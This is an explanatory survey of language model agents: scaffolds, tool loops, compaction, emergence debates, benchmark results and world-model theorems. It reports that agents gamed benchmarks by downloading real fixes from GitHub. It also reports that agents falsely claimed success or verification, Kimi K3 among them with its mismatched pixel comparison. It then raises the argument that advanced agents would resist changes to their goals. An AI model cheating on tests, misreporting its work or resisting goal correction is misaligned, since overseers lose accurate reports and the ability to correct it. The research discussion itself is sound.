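# Emergent and engineered agency in language models with tools and scratchpads

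## What a language model agent is and what is in dispute

A language model agent is a language model together with the software that feeds it text, carries out the actions it specifies and returns the results. Examples include coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A person types a request, and the program searches files, edits them and runs tests, sometimes for hours, before reporting back. During that time, the system can behave as if it had a goal, a memory of what it has tried and a fixed idea of what it is. Researchers and engineers disagree about what produces this apparent consistency and how far to rely on it. Some expect a lasting goal and identity to emerge on their own as models improve. Others hold that people must build these properties in and test for them, because they are not guaranteed to appear or last.

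### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, coded as numbers) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training, and on the text in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Nothing else carries over between requests. Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that models "start from the same blank slate" each time. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages only because the software resends the whole conversation with each new one.

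Tools work the same way. A system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the input, might explain that the model can look up the weather by writing a certain phrase with a city's name in it. When that phrase appears in the output, the software extracts it, calls the weather service and adds the answer to the next input. The model itself only produces text. The software around it (prompts, loop, tools, memory and checks) is the scaffold, which some engineers call the harness. The tool-use loop is the cycle in which the model writes an action, the software executes it and the result goes back to the model. Willison thinks a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work.

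Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a four-turn run in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts.

| Turn | What the model's input contains | What the model writes | What changes, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request | A command to run the tests | The transcript gains the test output: three failures |
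| 2 | All of that, plus the three failures | A request to read auth.ts and its test file | The transcript gains the text of both files; the disk stays as it was |
| 3 | All of that, plus the two files | An edit to auth.ts, then a command to rerun the tests | auth.ts changes on disk; the transcript gains the edit and three passes |
| 4 | All of that, plus the passing result | A sentence announcing the fix, with no tool request | The loop ends; the transcript remains available under a session number |

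The model's weights don't change during the task. What the agent found out about the bug is in the transcript, which the software keeps and resends each time, and in the repaired file, which would stay repaired if someone deleted the transcript. OpenAI's Codex has much the same design. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex sends the full history with every request, so the input after each tool call begins with an exact copy of the previous input.

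That history grows with each tool call, and an agent can make hundreds of calls in answer to a single message. When the history no longer fits in the context window, both companies' software replaces the old history with something shorter, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It advises users to put lasting rules in a CLAUDE.md file, because the software inserts that file into every request.

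A scratchpad is text that the model writes for its own later use. It can be temporary, like the task plan that the model in Codex updates through a special tool, or saved in a file that remains after the run ends. Anthropic describes the lasting kind as structured note-taking in external storage, which lets an agent track progress across sessions.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, formalize this anatomy by defining an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). The working state of the current run, $X_t$, is part of neither. It affects the next action and is usually discarded when the task ends. By this definition, the agent that fixed auth.ts is the same agent as before, unless the run saved something to its memory.

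### Four conditions for being one agent

We can ask whether such a system keeps its goals only if there is an identifiable system to ask about. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) set out four conditions that they regard as necessary but not sufficient for agency.

Identifiability means that an observer can tell the agent apart from its environment, the underlying model and other agents. This requires a criterion and a way to check whether a system meets it. If two coding agents run on the same model and share half their notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Anthropic's software lets a user fork a session, which gives two runs an identical past, so a shared history can't establish whether two runs are the same agent.

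Continuity means that information, commitments and identity carry over from step to step within a single run. Suppose the user begins by saying "leave the test file alone", compaction drops that sentence an hour later, and the agent then edits the file. Continuity has failed, even if each step was sensible given the input at that moment.

Persistence is the same requirement applied across separate runs and under disturbance. If the user opens a new session the next morning with the same scaffold and request, and the agent follows different rules, it has not persisted.

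Consistency means that the agent does not contradict itself in its descriptions, plans or actions, including when someone rewords a request. An agent is inconsistent if it reports that all tests passed when its transcript shows a failure, or if it produces incompatible plans for "tidy this module" and "clean up this module".

All of this allows an agent to change. Perrier and Bennett say that a system that cannot change is not an agent, and that the context determines which properties should stay the same.

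### Six things that can persist

"Persistent" is the most ambiguous of these words, since quite different things can persist. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes six of them.

- Interaction persistence keeps the state of a conversation from turn to turn. In Perrier and Bennett's vocabulary this is a form of continuity.
- Task persistence lets work pause, resume or carry on while the user is away.
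- Episodic memory stores observations and reflections across encounters. In the Generative Agents experiment, 25 simulated characters planned their days with the help of such records.
- Skill persistence preserves procedures from earlier tasks in a form the agent can run again. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a growing library of its own code.
- Environmental persistence belongs to the world: auth.ts stays repaired, or goes on changing, when no agent has it in view.
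- Authority persistence means that credentials or permission to act outlast the interaction in which someone granted them.

Any one of these six can easily last without the others. A scheduled agent may still have a working password long after the notes explaining why it has one are gone. Zhu and Cai treat lasting permissions as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because the policies and the people affected may have changed in the meantime. They also find the public evidence up to August 2026 much stronger for bounded episodes than for obligations that run over weeks or months. The list does not include a lasting goal or identity, so if an agent has one, some combination of the six has to maintain it.

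### Where a property comes from

In the third turn of the example, the agent reruns the tests after an edit. This habit could be an engineered property, secured by explicit parts of the scaffold. Anthropic offers "hooks" for this purpose, which are pieces of ordinary code that run at fixed points in the loop. They run outside the context window, so changes to the transcript can't remove them. The habit could equally be a trained-in property, which training rewarded or demonstrated and which is stored in the weights, so the model keeps it in any scaffold. Or it could be an emergent property of the whole system, which nobody designed or trained for and which appears only when this model is combined with these tools and this task.

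The three look alike from outside, and the difference matters mostly when something changes. Anyone can read a hook and see when it will run. A trained-in habit may weaken in situations unlike the training. Nobody has written down what an emergent habit depends on, so an upgrade to any part of the system could end it. Telling an emergent habit from a trained-in one requires knowing what the training contained, and the leading developers publish little about that, so reports that a commercial model's behaviour "just emerged" deserve some caution.

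Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that people rarely describe engineered systems as emergent, because someone designed or trained them towards a target behaviour. They contrast these systems with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure even though no design, learning or selection aimed at that.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Research on language models mostly uses "emergent" differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition became a standard example. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (weights), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues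 also applied the idea to techniques such as the scratchpad, in which a model is trained to write out its intermediate steps. This training helped with eight-digit addition only in models with about 40 million parameters or more.

The reply came in 2023. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ digits are right. Treating the digits as independent, which is only roughly true,

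$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

If a model's chance $p$ of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Rescoring the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by counting wrong digits made the curves smooth, and testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models performed above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, neither of which gives partial credit.

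This explained a lot, though apparently not everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures and still found that performance began to rise only once the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models through training, with ten random starting points for each size. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The timing of the rise varied between starting points, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten models succeeded at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million.

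The researchers also found that, at the jump, the model learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability. These were tiny models doing one-token tasks, and the jump occurred over the course of training, whereas the 2022 claim was about model size. Still, some abilities do appear suddenly, even if many of the famous jumps resulted from how the tasks were scored.

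The arithmetic behind the mirage argument also applies to agents, because a long run is an all-or-nothing test. If one error in a hundred steps ruins the job, and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90% of the time. An observer could easily mistake this difference for a new trait, such as steadiness of purpose, when the only change was a small gain in accuracy per step.

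In a second sense, "emergent" describes any ability that nobody explicitly trained, such as reasoning by analogy, whether or not it appeared suddenly. This sense best fits an emergent property of an agent. In a third sense, used by physicists and complexity scientists, a system has emergent properties when a much shorter description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water behaves without tracking molecules.

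### The hope, and the case against relying on it

Those who expect stable agency to arise by itself can point to earlier pessimism about language models that proved wrong. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign. The claim that an agent needs a special module for its goals or its identity may be wrong in the same way. A system that forgets what it is doing, or can't tell its own notes from someone else's, does not finish long tasks, so whatever makes models better at those tasks should also make them more stable, without anyone specifying how. The loop and the scratchpad already supply feedback and a lasting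 record. Order in nature can also persist without anyone maintaining it, as when a whirlpool keeps its shape while the water in it is constantly replaced. If agents work like that, their stability will come from the interaction of simple parts and recover by itself after a disturbance, and today's elaborate scaffolds will turn out to have been a temporary aid.

Critics can accept all of those successes and still refuse to rely on the next one. A language model agent's goal is mostly a passage of text among much other text, and one bad summary can delete it. Pressure to perform improves whatever the task measures, but an hour-long test doesn't measure how the agent will behave next month. If nobody can predict when an ability will emerge, and in small models this depends on the random starting point, then nobody can promise that a particular kind of steadiness will emerge before people need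 it or survive the next model update. When nobody has specified a property, engineers have no specification to test it against, and they don't know which part to repair when it fails. Perrier and Bennett go further and argue that memory and tools only mask an instability inherent in the models. On this view, if an agent has real authority, such as over a company's payments, its goals and limits belong where people can inspect and enforce them, and its operators should keep testing whether they hold.

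## Simple loops compared with elaborate scaffolds on the same tasks

The best evidence for the hope is that a very simple tool-use loop, which mostly failed with the models of 2023, now fixes nearly every bug in a well-known test set when run with newer models.

### The loops of 2023

The simple loop goes back to ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023. They prompted a model to write brief reasoning and then an action, such as a search, and gave it the result before asking it to reason again.

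Two open-source programs from that spring, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, ran the loop without a person. An AutoGPT user typed in a role and a few goals, and GPT-4 then chose commands, using web search, files and a searchable store of past results. BabyAGI cycled through three prompts: do the first task on a list, add new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list. Enthusiasts expected such programs to run a small business or a research project alone. Most runs failed, as agents repeated the same search, split tasks into ever more subtasks, lost track of results they already had, or reported success without having produced anything. Late in 2023 Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. AutoGPT running on GPT-4 solved almost none of the medium-difficulty questions.

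The same failures appear when the model is small enough. Wang and Huang's *Mingbird* (2026) describes models of a few billion parameters that quit before writing the requested file, repeat a single action until time runs out, or claim success without checking. Their follow-up, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), used 18 tasks that each require the agent to produce files. With models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal loop, produced none of the required files in 69% of runs, compared with 6% for Mingbird, a scaffold that Wang and Huang wrote for small models. Removing a rule that blocks repeated actions lowered Mingbird's average score with the smallest model by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models seem to provide this kind of control themselves.

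### The same loop with later models

mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, the command line. It has no planner, no memory store and no compaction, so a run simply stops if the transcript outgrows the context window. Its developers, at Princeton and Stanford, had put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces for an earlier agent in 2024. On the mini-swe-agent project page they write that, with more capable models, "a lot of this is not needed at all".

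The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, 231 of them from the web framework Django. The agent receives the code and a description of the issue, and it succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms. The scores below come from the official leaderboard, which *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and Willison reproduce, and from a separate Vals AI leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

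| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Issues resolved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | Hu and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | Willison |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI |

The last figure dates from September 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 96% in the same loop. Vals AI has since archived the test. Versions and settings differ between these runs, which could explain a gap of a few points but not the rise of 44 points.

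Some of this performance could come from cheating, because the issues and their fixes are public. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents with web access downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent still solved 37 of the 45 hardest issues and 93% of 391 others offline. Even without network access, a model may reproduce fixes it memorized during training.

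The advantage of larger scaffolds on this test has shrunk. Hu and colleagues calculate that OpenHands, a full-featured open-source agent, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap between scaffolds, so the hardest issues are more informative. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest issues in the bare loop, 36 or 37 in Claude Code, and 38 in OpenCode, another full-featured agent.

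### Do better models depend less on the scaffold?

Scaffolds should matter less as models improve if better models do for themselves what scaffolds used to do for them. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered that prediction before collecting any data. Five models answered 139 GAIA questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts planned for each question. The scaffolds were a plain ReAct loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a complete plan before executing it.

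The prediction failed on the 86 harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points, the largest in the study. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had gaps of 22 and 26 points. The prediction held for these three models on the 53 easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. These figures leave out attempts spoiled by an error in Anthropic's interface. If those attempts count as wrong answers, Opus's gap on the harder questions falls to 14 points.

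Planning probably accounts for only part of the 28 points. The ReAct loop had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had. The two elaborate scaffolds, which had the same tools, helped Opus about equally. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off to stay within budget, so a written plan may have replaced thinking that the model would have done unprompted with reasoning on. Similarly, when Liu and Han turned reasoning off in one Qwen model, its score on the 45 hard issues fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two larger scaffolds.

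*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. It tested five models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, whether Claude or GPT scored higher depended on the scaffold.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
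| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

PI, the simplest of the four scaffolds, has four tools and was the best scaffold for GPT but the worst for Claude. GPT never got its highest score with Codex, its developer's own scaffold, so a developer's scaffold was not reliably the best for its model.

The transcripts explain part of this. The model itself started the response to 180 of 192 sampled failures, but the outcome of a run often depended on whether the model found out that something had failed. In one task, the agent had to move text in an image, and Kimi K3 wrote a command that left the image editor waiting forever. PI puts no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then diagnosed the mistake, checked the image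 and finished, all within 11 minutes. A time limit is much simpler to build than a planner, but Kimi could not recover without one in this task.

Li and colleagues, however, counted one run per task and did not measure how much the scores vary by chance. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest issues, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning a scaffold without changes. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set of easier issues, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

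There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't resume replies that had hit the length limit, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard issues. The scaffold had a larger effect on cost, which differed by a factor of 3 to 4 with one model. Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to PI looks too large to be luck, but many of the smaller differences among the 66 combinations might not reappear in a second run.

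The same caution applies to a result that favours simplicity. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 small research tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents, such as recognizing that a line of work is a dead end. With Claude Opus 4.7, mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop, completed 56 tasks (68.3%), the feature-rich Hermes Agent 53 (64.6%) and Claude Code 51 (62.2%). Hermes did better than the bare loop with two other models. But mini-SWE-agent scored at least slightly higher than Claude Code with all four models that ran in both, so Claude Code's extra machinery brought no visible benefit on these tasks.

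A more elaborate scaffold does help on some larger tasks. Hu and colleagues ran ten models, with reasoning off, in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop, and OpenCode, which has more structure. On a harder set of issue repairs, OpenCode's lead narrowed from 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest, and the newest DeepSeek model did almost equally well in both. ProgramBench requires an agent to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. There OpenCode helped only the strongest models consistently, apparently because weaker models can't use the extra structure. On the full set of tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 51.7.

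*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds and also found mixed results. Stronger models varied less across scaffolds on one success measure (a correlation of −0.73 between average score and spread), but not when only full credit counted (+0.16). The general claim that scaffolds matter less as models improve is therefore wrong, or at least premature. It holds well for bug repair but poorly for open-ended work.

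### Memory and self-improvement by prompting

A bare loop might still lack abilities that people usually build as separate modules, such as long-term memory. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JAZ, a framework in which the model acts by writing Python code. That code can call `invoke`, a function that starts a fresh copy of the model on a task. Everything the model has seen, including its own history, is also a variable that the code can search or pass on.

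These two features are enough for a form of memory. When the context window is nearly full, the model calls `invoke` and hands the remaining work to a fresh copy of itself, along with a summary, a list of next steps and a pointer to the complete history. Unlike an agent after ordinary compaction, the new copy can still look up the original text.

StuLife is an ordered series of 1,284 tasks from a simulated student's academic year, and completing it takes thousands of model calls. Some tasks depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. On those tasks, the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 73% in JAZ and 62% to 67% with Letta, a specialized memory system that cost three to five times as much. The model scored 39% in a version of JAZ that could start fresh copies but could not treat its history as a variable.

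The self-improvement experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The agent rewrote its own prompt and tools after feedback on each task and scored 74%. A plain loop scored 68%, and ACE, a system designed for self-improvement, scored 70% to 75%.

Engineers wrote the warning that appears when the context window fills up, the code template for handing over, and a guard that makes the agent continue if it stops before attempting every task. The memory strategy is therefore engineered, even though it is written mostly as prompt text. The result shows that one general mechanism can replace several special-purpose modules, but it does not show that memory will emerge by itself.

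### How much is trained in

There is another explanation for why the loop began to work: developers now train models inside it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, set out formally how reinforcement learning on multi-step tool tasks works. At step $t$ the model's input is

$$s_t = (p, q, \mathcal{T}_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ the request and $\mathcal{T}_{t-1}$ the history of actions and results so far. The model, with weights $\theta$, writes an action $a_t$. The software returns a result $e_t$, and both join the history. When the run $\tau$ is over it earns a reward $R(\tau)$, which could be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward, $\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$.

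A widely used method, group-relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. In its standard form, attempt $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and the actions in the failed runs less likely. If runs in which the agent reruns the tests after an edit succeed more often, the agent learns to do this without anyone demonstrating it. A habit trained this way is easy to mistake for an emergent one.

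*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes planning, tool use, checking and error recovery as behaviours that training increasingly builds into the model's weights. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports doing this directly, by fine-tuning models on their own filtered runs so that the scaffold's benefit remains after its removal, though the result depended on the model's size. A simple loop may therefore do well partly because the model has been trained to do what an older, more elaborate scaffold did. Hu and colleagues also suspect task-specific training, because the benefit of scaffolds shrank on bug repair, which the industry has worked on for years, but not on newer kinds of task.

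Trained habits can also fail to transfer to new tools or scaffolds. Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen models on household tasks in a text world, where the agent moves objects with commands such as Go and Take. They then renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five, leaving the tasks unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with minimal tool descriptions then succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the same model without that training. In a closely related run, 81% of the trained model's commands were invalid, and it invented plausible tool names. Training with rich tool descriptions reduced the damage, with success falling from 86.9% to 69.6% under a second training method. Liu and Han cite a similar finding by Thangarajah and colleagues, whose models lost up to 29 points outside the scaffold they were fine-tuned in.

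The largest models depend less on a particular scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in other developers' scaffolds as in Claude Code, so what it learned in training is not tied to one set of tools.

Measuring how much of the rise from 52.8% to 97% comes from training on tool tasks would require running the same model in the same loop before and after that training. Training is the more likely explanation for most of the gain on bug repair, where success is easy to score automatically and the commercial reward is obvious. Emergence is a more plausible explanation when a model handles something it can't have practised. JAZ's handover is closer to that, although the model had a template to follow and had surely seen plenty of similar code.

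### Success on a task is not persistence

Almost all of these benchmarks use bounded tasks. A SWE-bench run begins with one issue and a fresh copy of the code, and with Claude Opus 5 it takes under ten minutes on average. Tests then score the result, and the next run keeps nothing from the last. The agent gets no competing goal, and no one checks the next day whether it still follows the same rules. Engineers who want agents to work for days use much more than a simple loop.

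Few benchmark runs are long enough for forgetting to do harm. When Li, Zhou and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, the software had to compress the transcript in only one of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. On ProgramBench, where runs are longer, Hu and colleagues added compression to mini-SWE-agent, and scores fell by 4.9 points with one model and 3.9 with another, probably because the summaries dropped requirements that the agent still needed. StuLife comes closest to testing continuity, since its agent must use old information over thousands of steps, but it measures recall within one long run, not whether an agent keeps its commitments across separate runs.

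One study, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), rewrote code without changing what it does and measured how many more issues the agents then failed to fix. The fix rate of mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop, fell by 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 on a harder set, while that of the more elaborate OpenCode fell by 1.7 and 3.7. This is modest evidence that a simple loop is at least as consistent as an elaborate one.

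A model can drift from its goal even in a bounded run. One Terminal-Bench task requires a game-console chip whose video output matches a reference pixel for pixel. Kimi K3, working in openJiuwen, removed most of the errors with real repairs. The rest disappeared from its check only because it compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console. When the scaffold prompted it to check every requirement again, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. The scaffold had not compressed the transcript, so the model could still read the original instruction. In DeepSeek Harness, the same model repaired the remaining defect and passed. In 35 of the 45 Terminal-Bench tasks it failed in openJiuwen, Kimi K3 reported that it had verified every requirement.

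## Proofs and experiments on structure that comes with competence

Very different agents could get the same benchmark score. Some theorists want to narrow the possibilities by proving that every system that succeeds at a broad enough range of tasks must have a certain feature. Success would then be evidence of that feature, whether or not anyone designed it. Such a proof would be the strongest reason to expect parts of agency to emerge.

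### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) named a type of result that describes what kind of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a neural network, or a market that bankrupts unprofitable traders. The theorem might show that the surviving agents have a goal of a certain mathematical form or a model of their surroundings. Wentworth also asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one.

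Many of these theorems prove that any strategy without the feature is dominated, meaning that some alternative does better in one respect and no worse in any other. They don't cover selection, so we have to assume that selection finds the alternative. That assumption needs its own evidence, because training might stop too early or the network might be unable to represent the better strategy.

Wentworth conceded that the existing theorems had holes. One of these theorems is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must respond to each state with a fixed action. People often quote the theorem as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, but a controller that does the same thing in every state would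 meet the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues then prove something closer to the popular claim.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full, every state can be reached from every other, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

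A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step". It can also offer several sequences, any of which will do. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. It doesn't have to be perfect. The regret condition requires only that, for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

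$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi),$$

where the maximum is over all possible rules $\pi$. With $\delta = 0.2$, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how anyone built or trained it.

The proof recovers the odds from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that a robot can press a button on a stalled machine, which then restarts with probability 0.7. We don't know that number and can only watch the robot. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm first and then see at most $k$ restarts in five presses, or raise its right arm first and then see more than $k$. Between presses, it can take as long as it likes to return the machine to its stalled state. Since the robot can't influence the restarts, the best it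 can do is pick the more likely side, and its first move shows us which side it picked.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ restarts | Chance of more than $k$ restarts | First move of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% | Right arm |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | Right arm |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | Right arm |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches arms at $k = 4$. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts 0.5 from $k$ and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 3.5/5 = 0.7. This matches the true value exactly only by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. A robot with $\delta = 0.2$ could switch at $k = 3$, where the two sides are nearly equal, and the estimate would then be 0.5.

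More presses give a finer estimate. Five presses make a goal of depth 11: one subgoal for the first move and two for each press (reaching the machine and pressing, then seeing the required result). In general, if $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate,

$$|\hat{p} - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}\;p\,(1-p)}.$$

For a perfect agent and a true probability of 0.7, the bound is 0.205 at depth 11 and 0.0205 at depth 1,001, so a hundred times the depth makes it ten times tighter. (Strictly, the bound applies to the uncorrected estimate, 0.8 in the example, rather than the one with the half-step correction.) An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may fail most of the time, gives the same bound at about ten times the depth. Competence over long horizons thus implies an accurate model even when failures are common. Rare events are the exception, because at depth 11 the bound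 for a probability of 0.01 is about 0.04, and the agent may have learned nothing useful about them.

An agent can perfectly meet goals that must come true on the next step if it knows which action is most likely to reach each target. It will choose the same action whether its chances are 60% against 50% or 6% against 5%, so its choices show which action is more likely to succeed but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can put even a rough bound on any of these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

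Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. At depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the regret condition, but the extraction worked because the agents did well on average. Since these agents planned with an explicit world model from the start, the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without one acquires it.

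*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxed several of the assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, because at one half it could toss a coin between the two arms every time and reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, simpler goals are also enough. Each goal is a choice between only two sequences, such as one restart or five failures in a row.

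Cifuentes also dropped the requirement that the agent sees the state. The theorem still holds, even if all states look identical to the agent. Moving at random will eventually produce the required button presses, and there is no penalty for taking a very long time, so only the agent's first choice is informed. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, and Cifuentes notes that it might also fail if speed mattered.

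### Why a world model is not a lasting goal

These theorems give some solid support to the hope for emergence. Under their conditions, a broadly competent agent has a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designers intended it to. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain unplanned abilities in large models, because a world model learned for some tasks can serve others.

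The theorems are much less useful for deciding whether an agent stays the same. The rule that defines the agent takes its goal as an input at every step. If compaction deletes "leave the test file alone" from a coding agent's transcript, the rule receives a different goal, and the theorem gives no reason to favour the old goal over the new one. A world model doesn't identify an agent either, because two agents that are both very good in the same environment must have nearly the same model of it, however different their rules and histories.

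The theorems also don't specify where the world model is stored. In a language model agent, the rule that turns histories into actions belongs to the whole system, so part of the world model could be in the weights and part in a notes file, which someone could delete.

### Must a competent agent have coherent preferences?

An older argument concerns goals more directly. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, ending up where it began but three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Many writers on AI safety inferred that a sufficiently advanced agent would avoid this, and so must act as if it maximized expected utility, meaning that it gave each outcome a number, weighted the numbers by probability and chose the option with the highest total. They often added that such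 an agent would resist attempts to change its goals, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve its present ones. If so, goals, including unwanted ones, would persist without a scaffold to maintain them.

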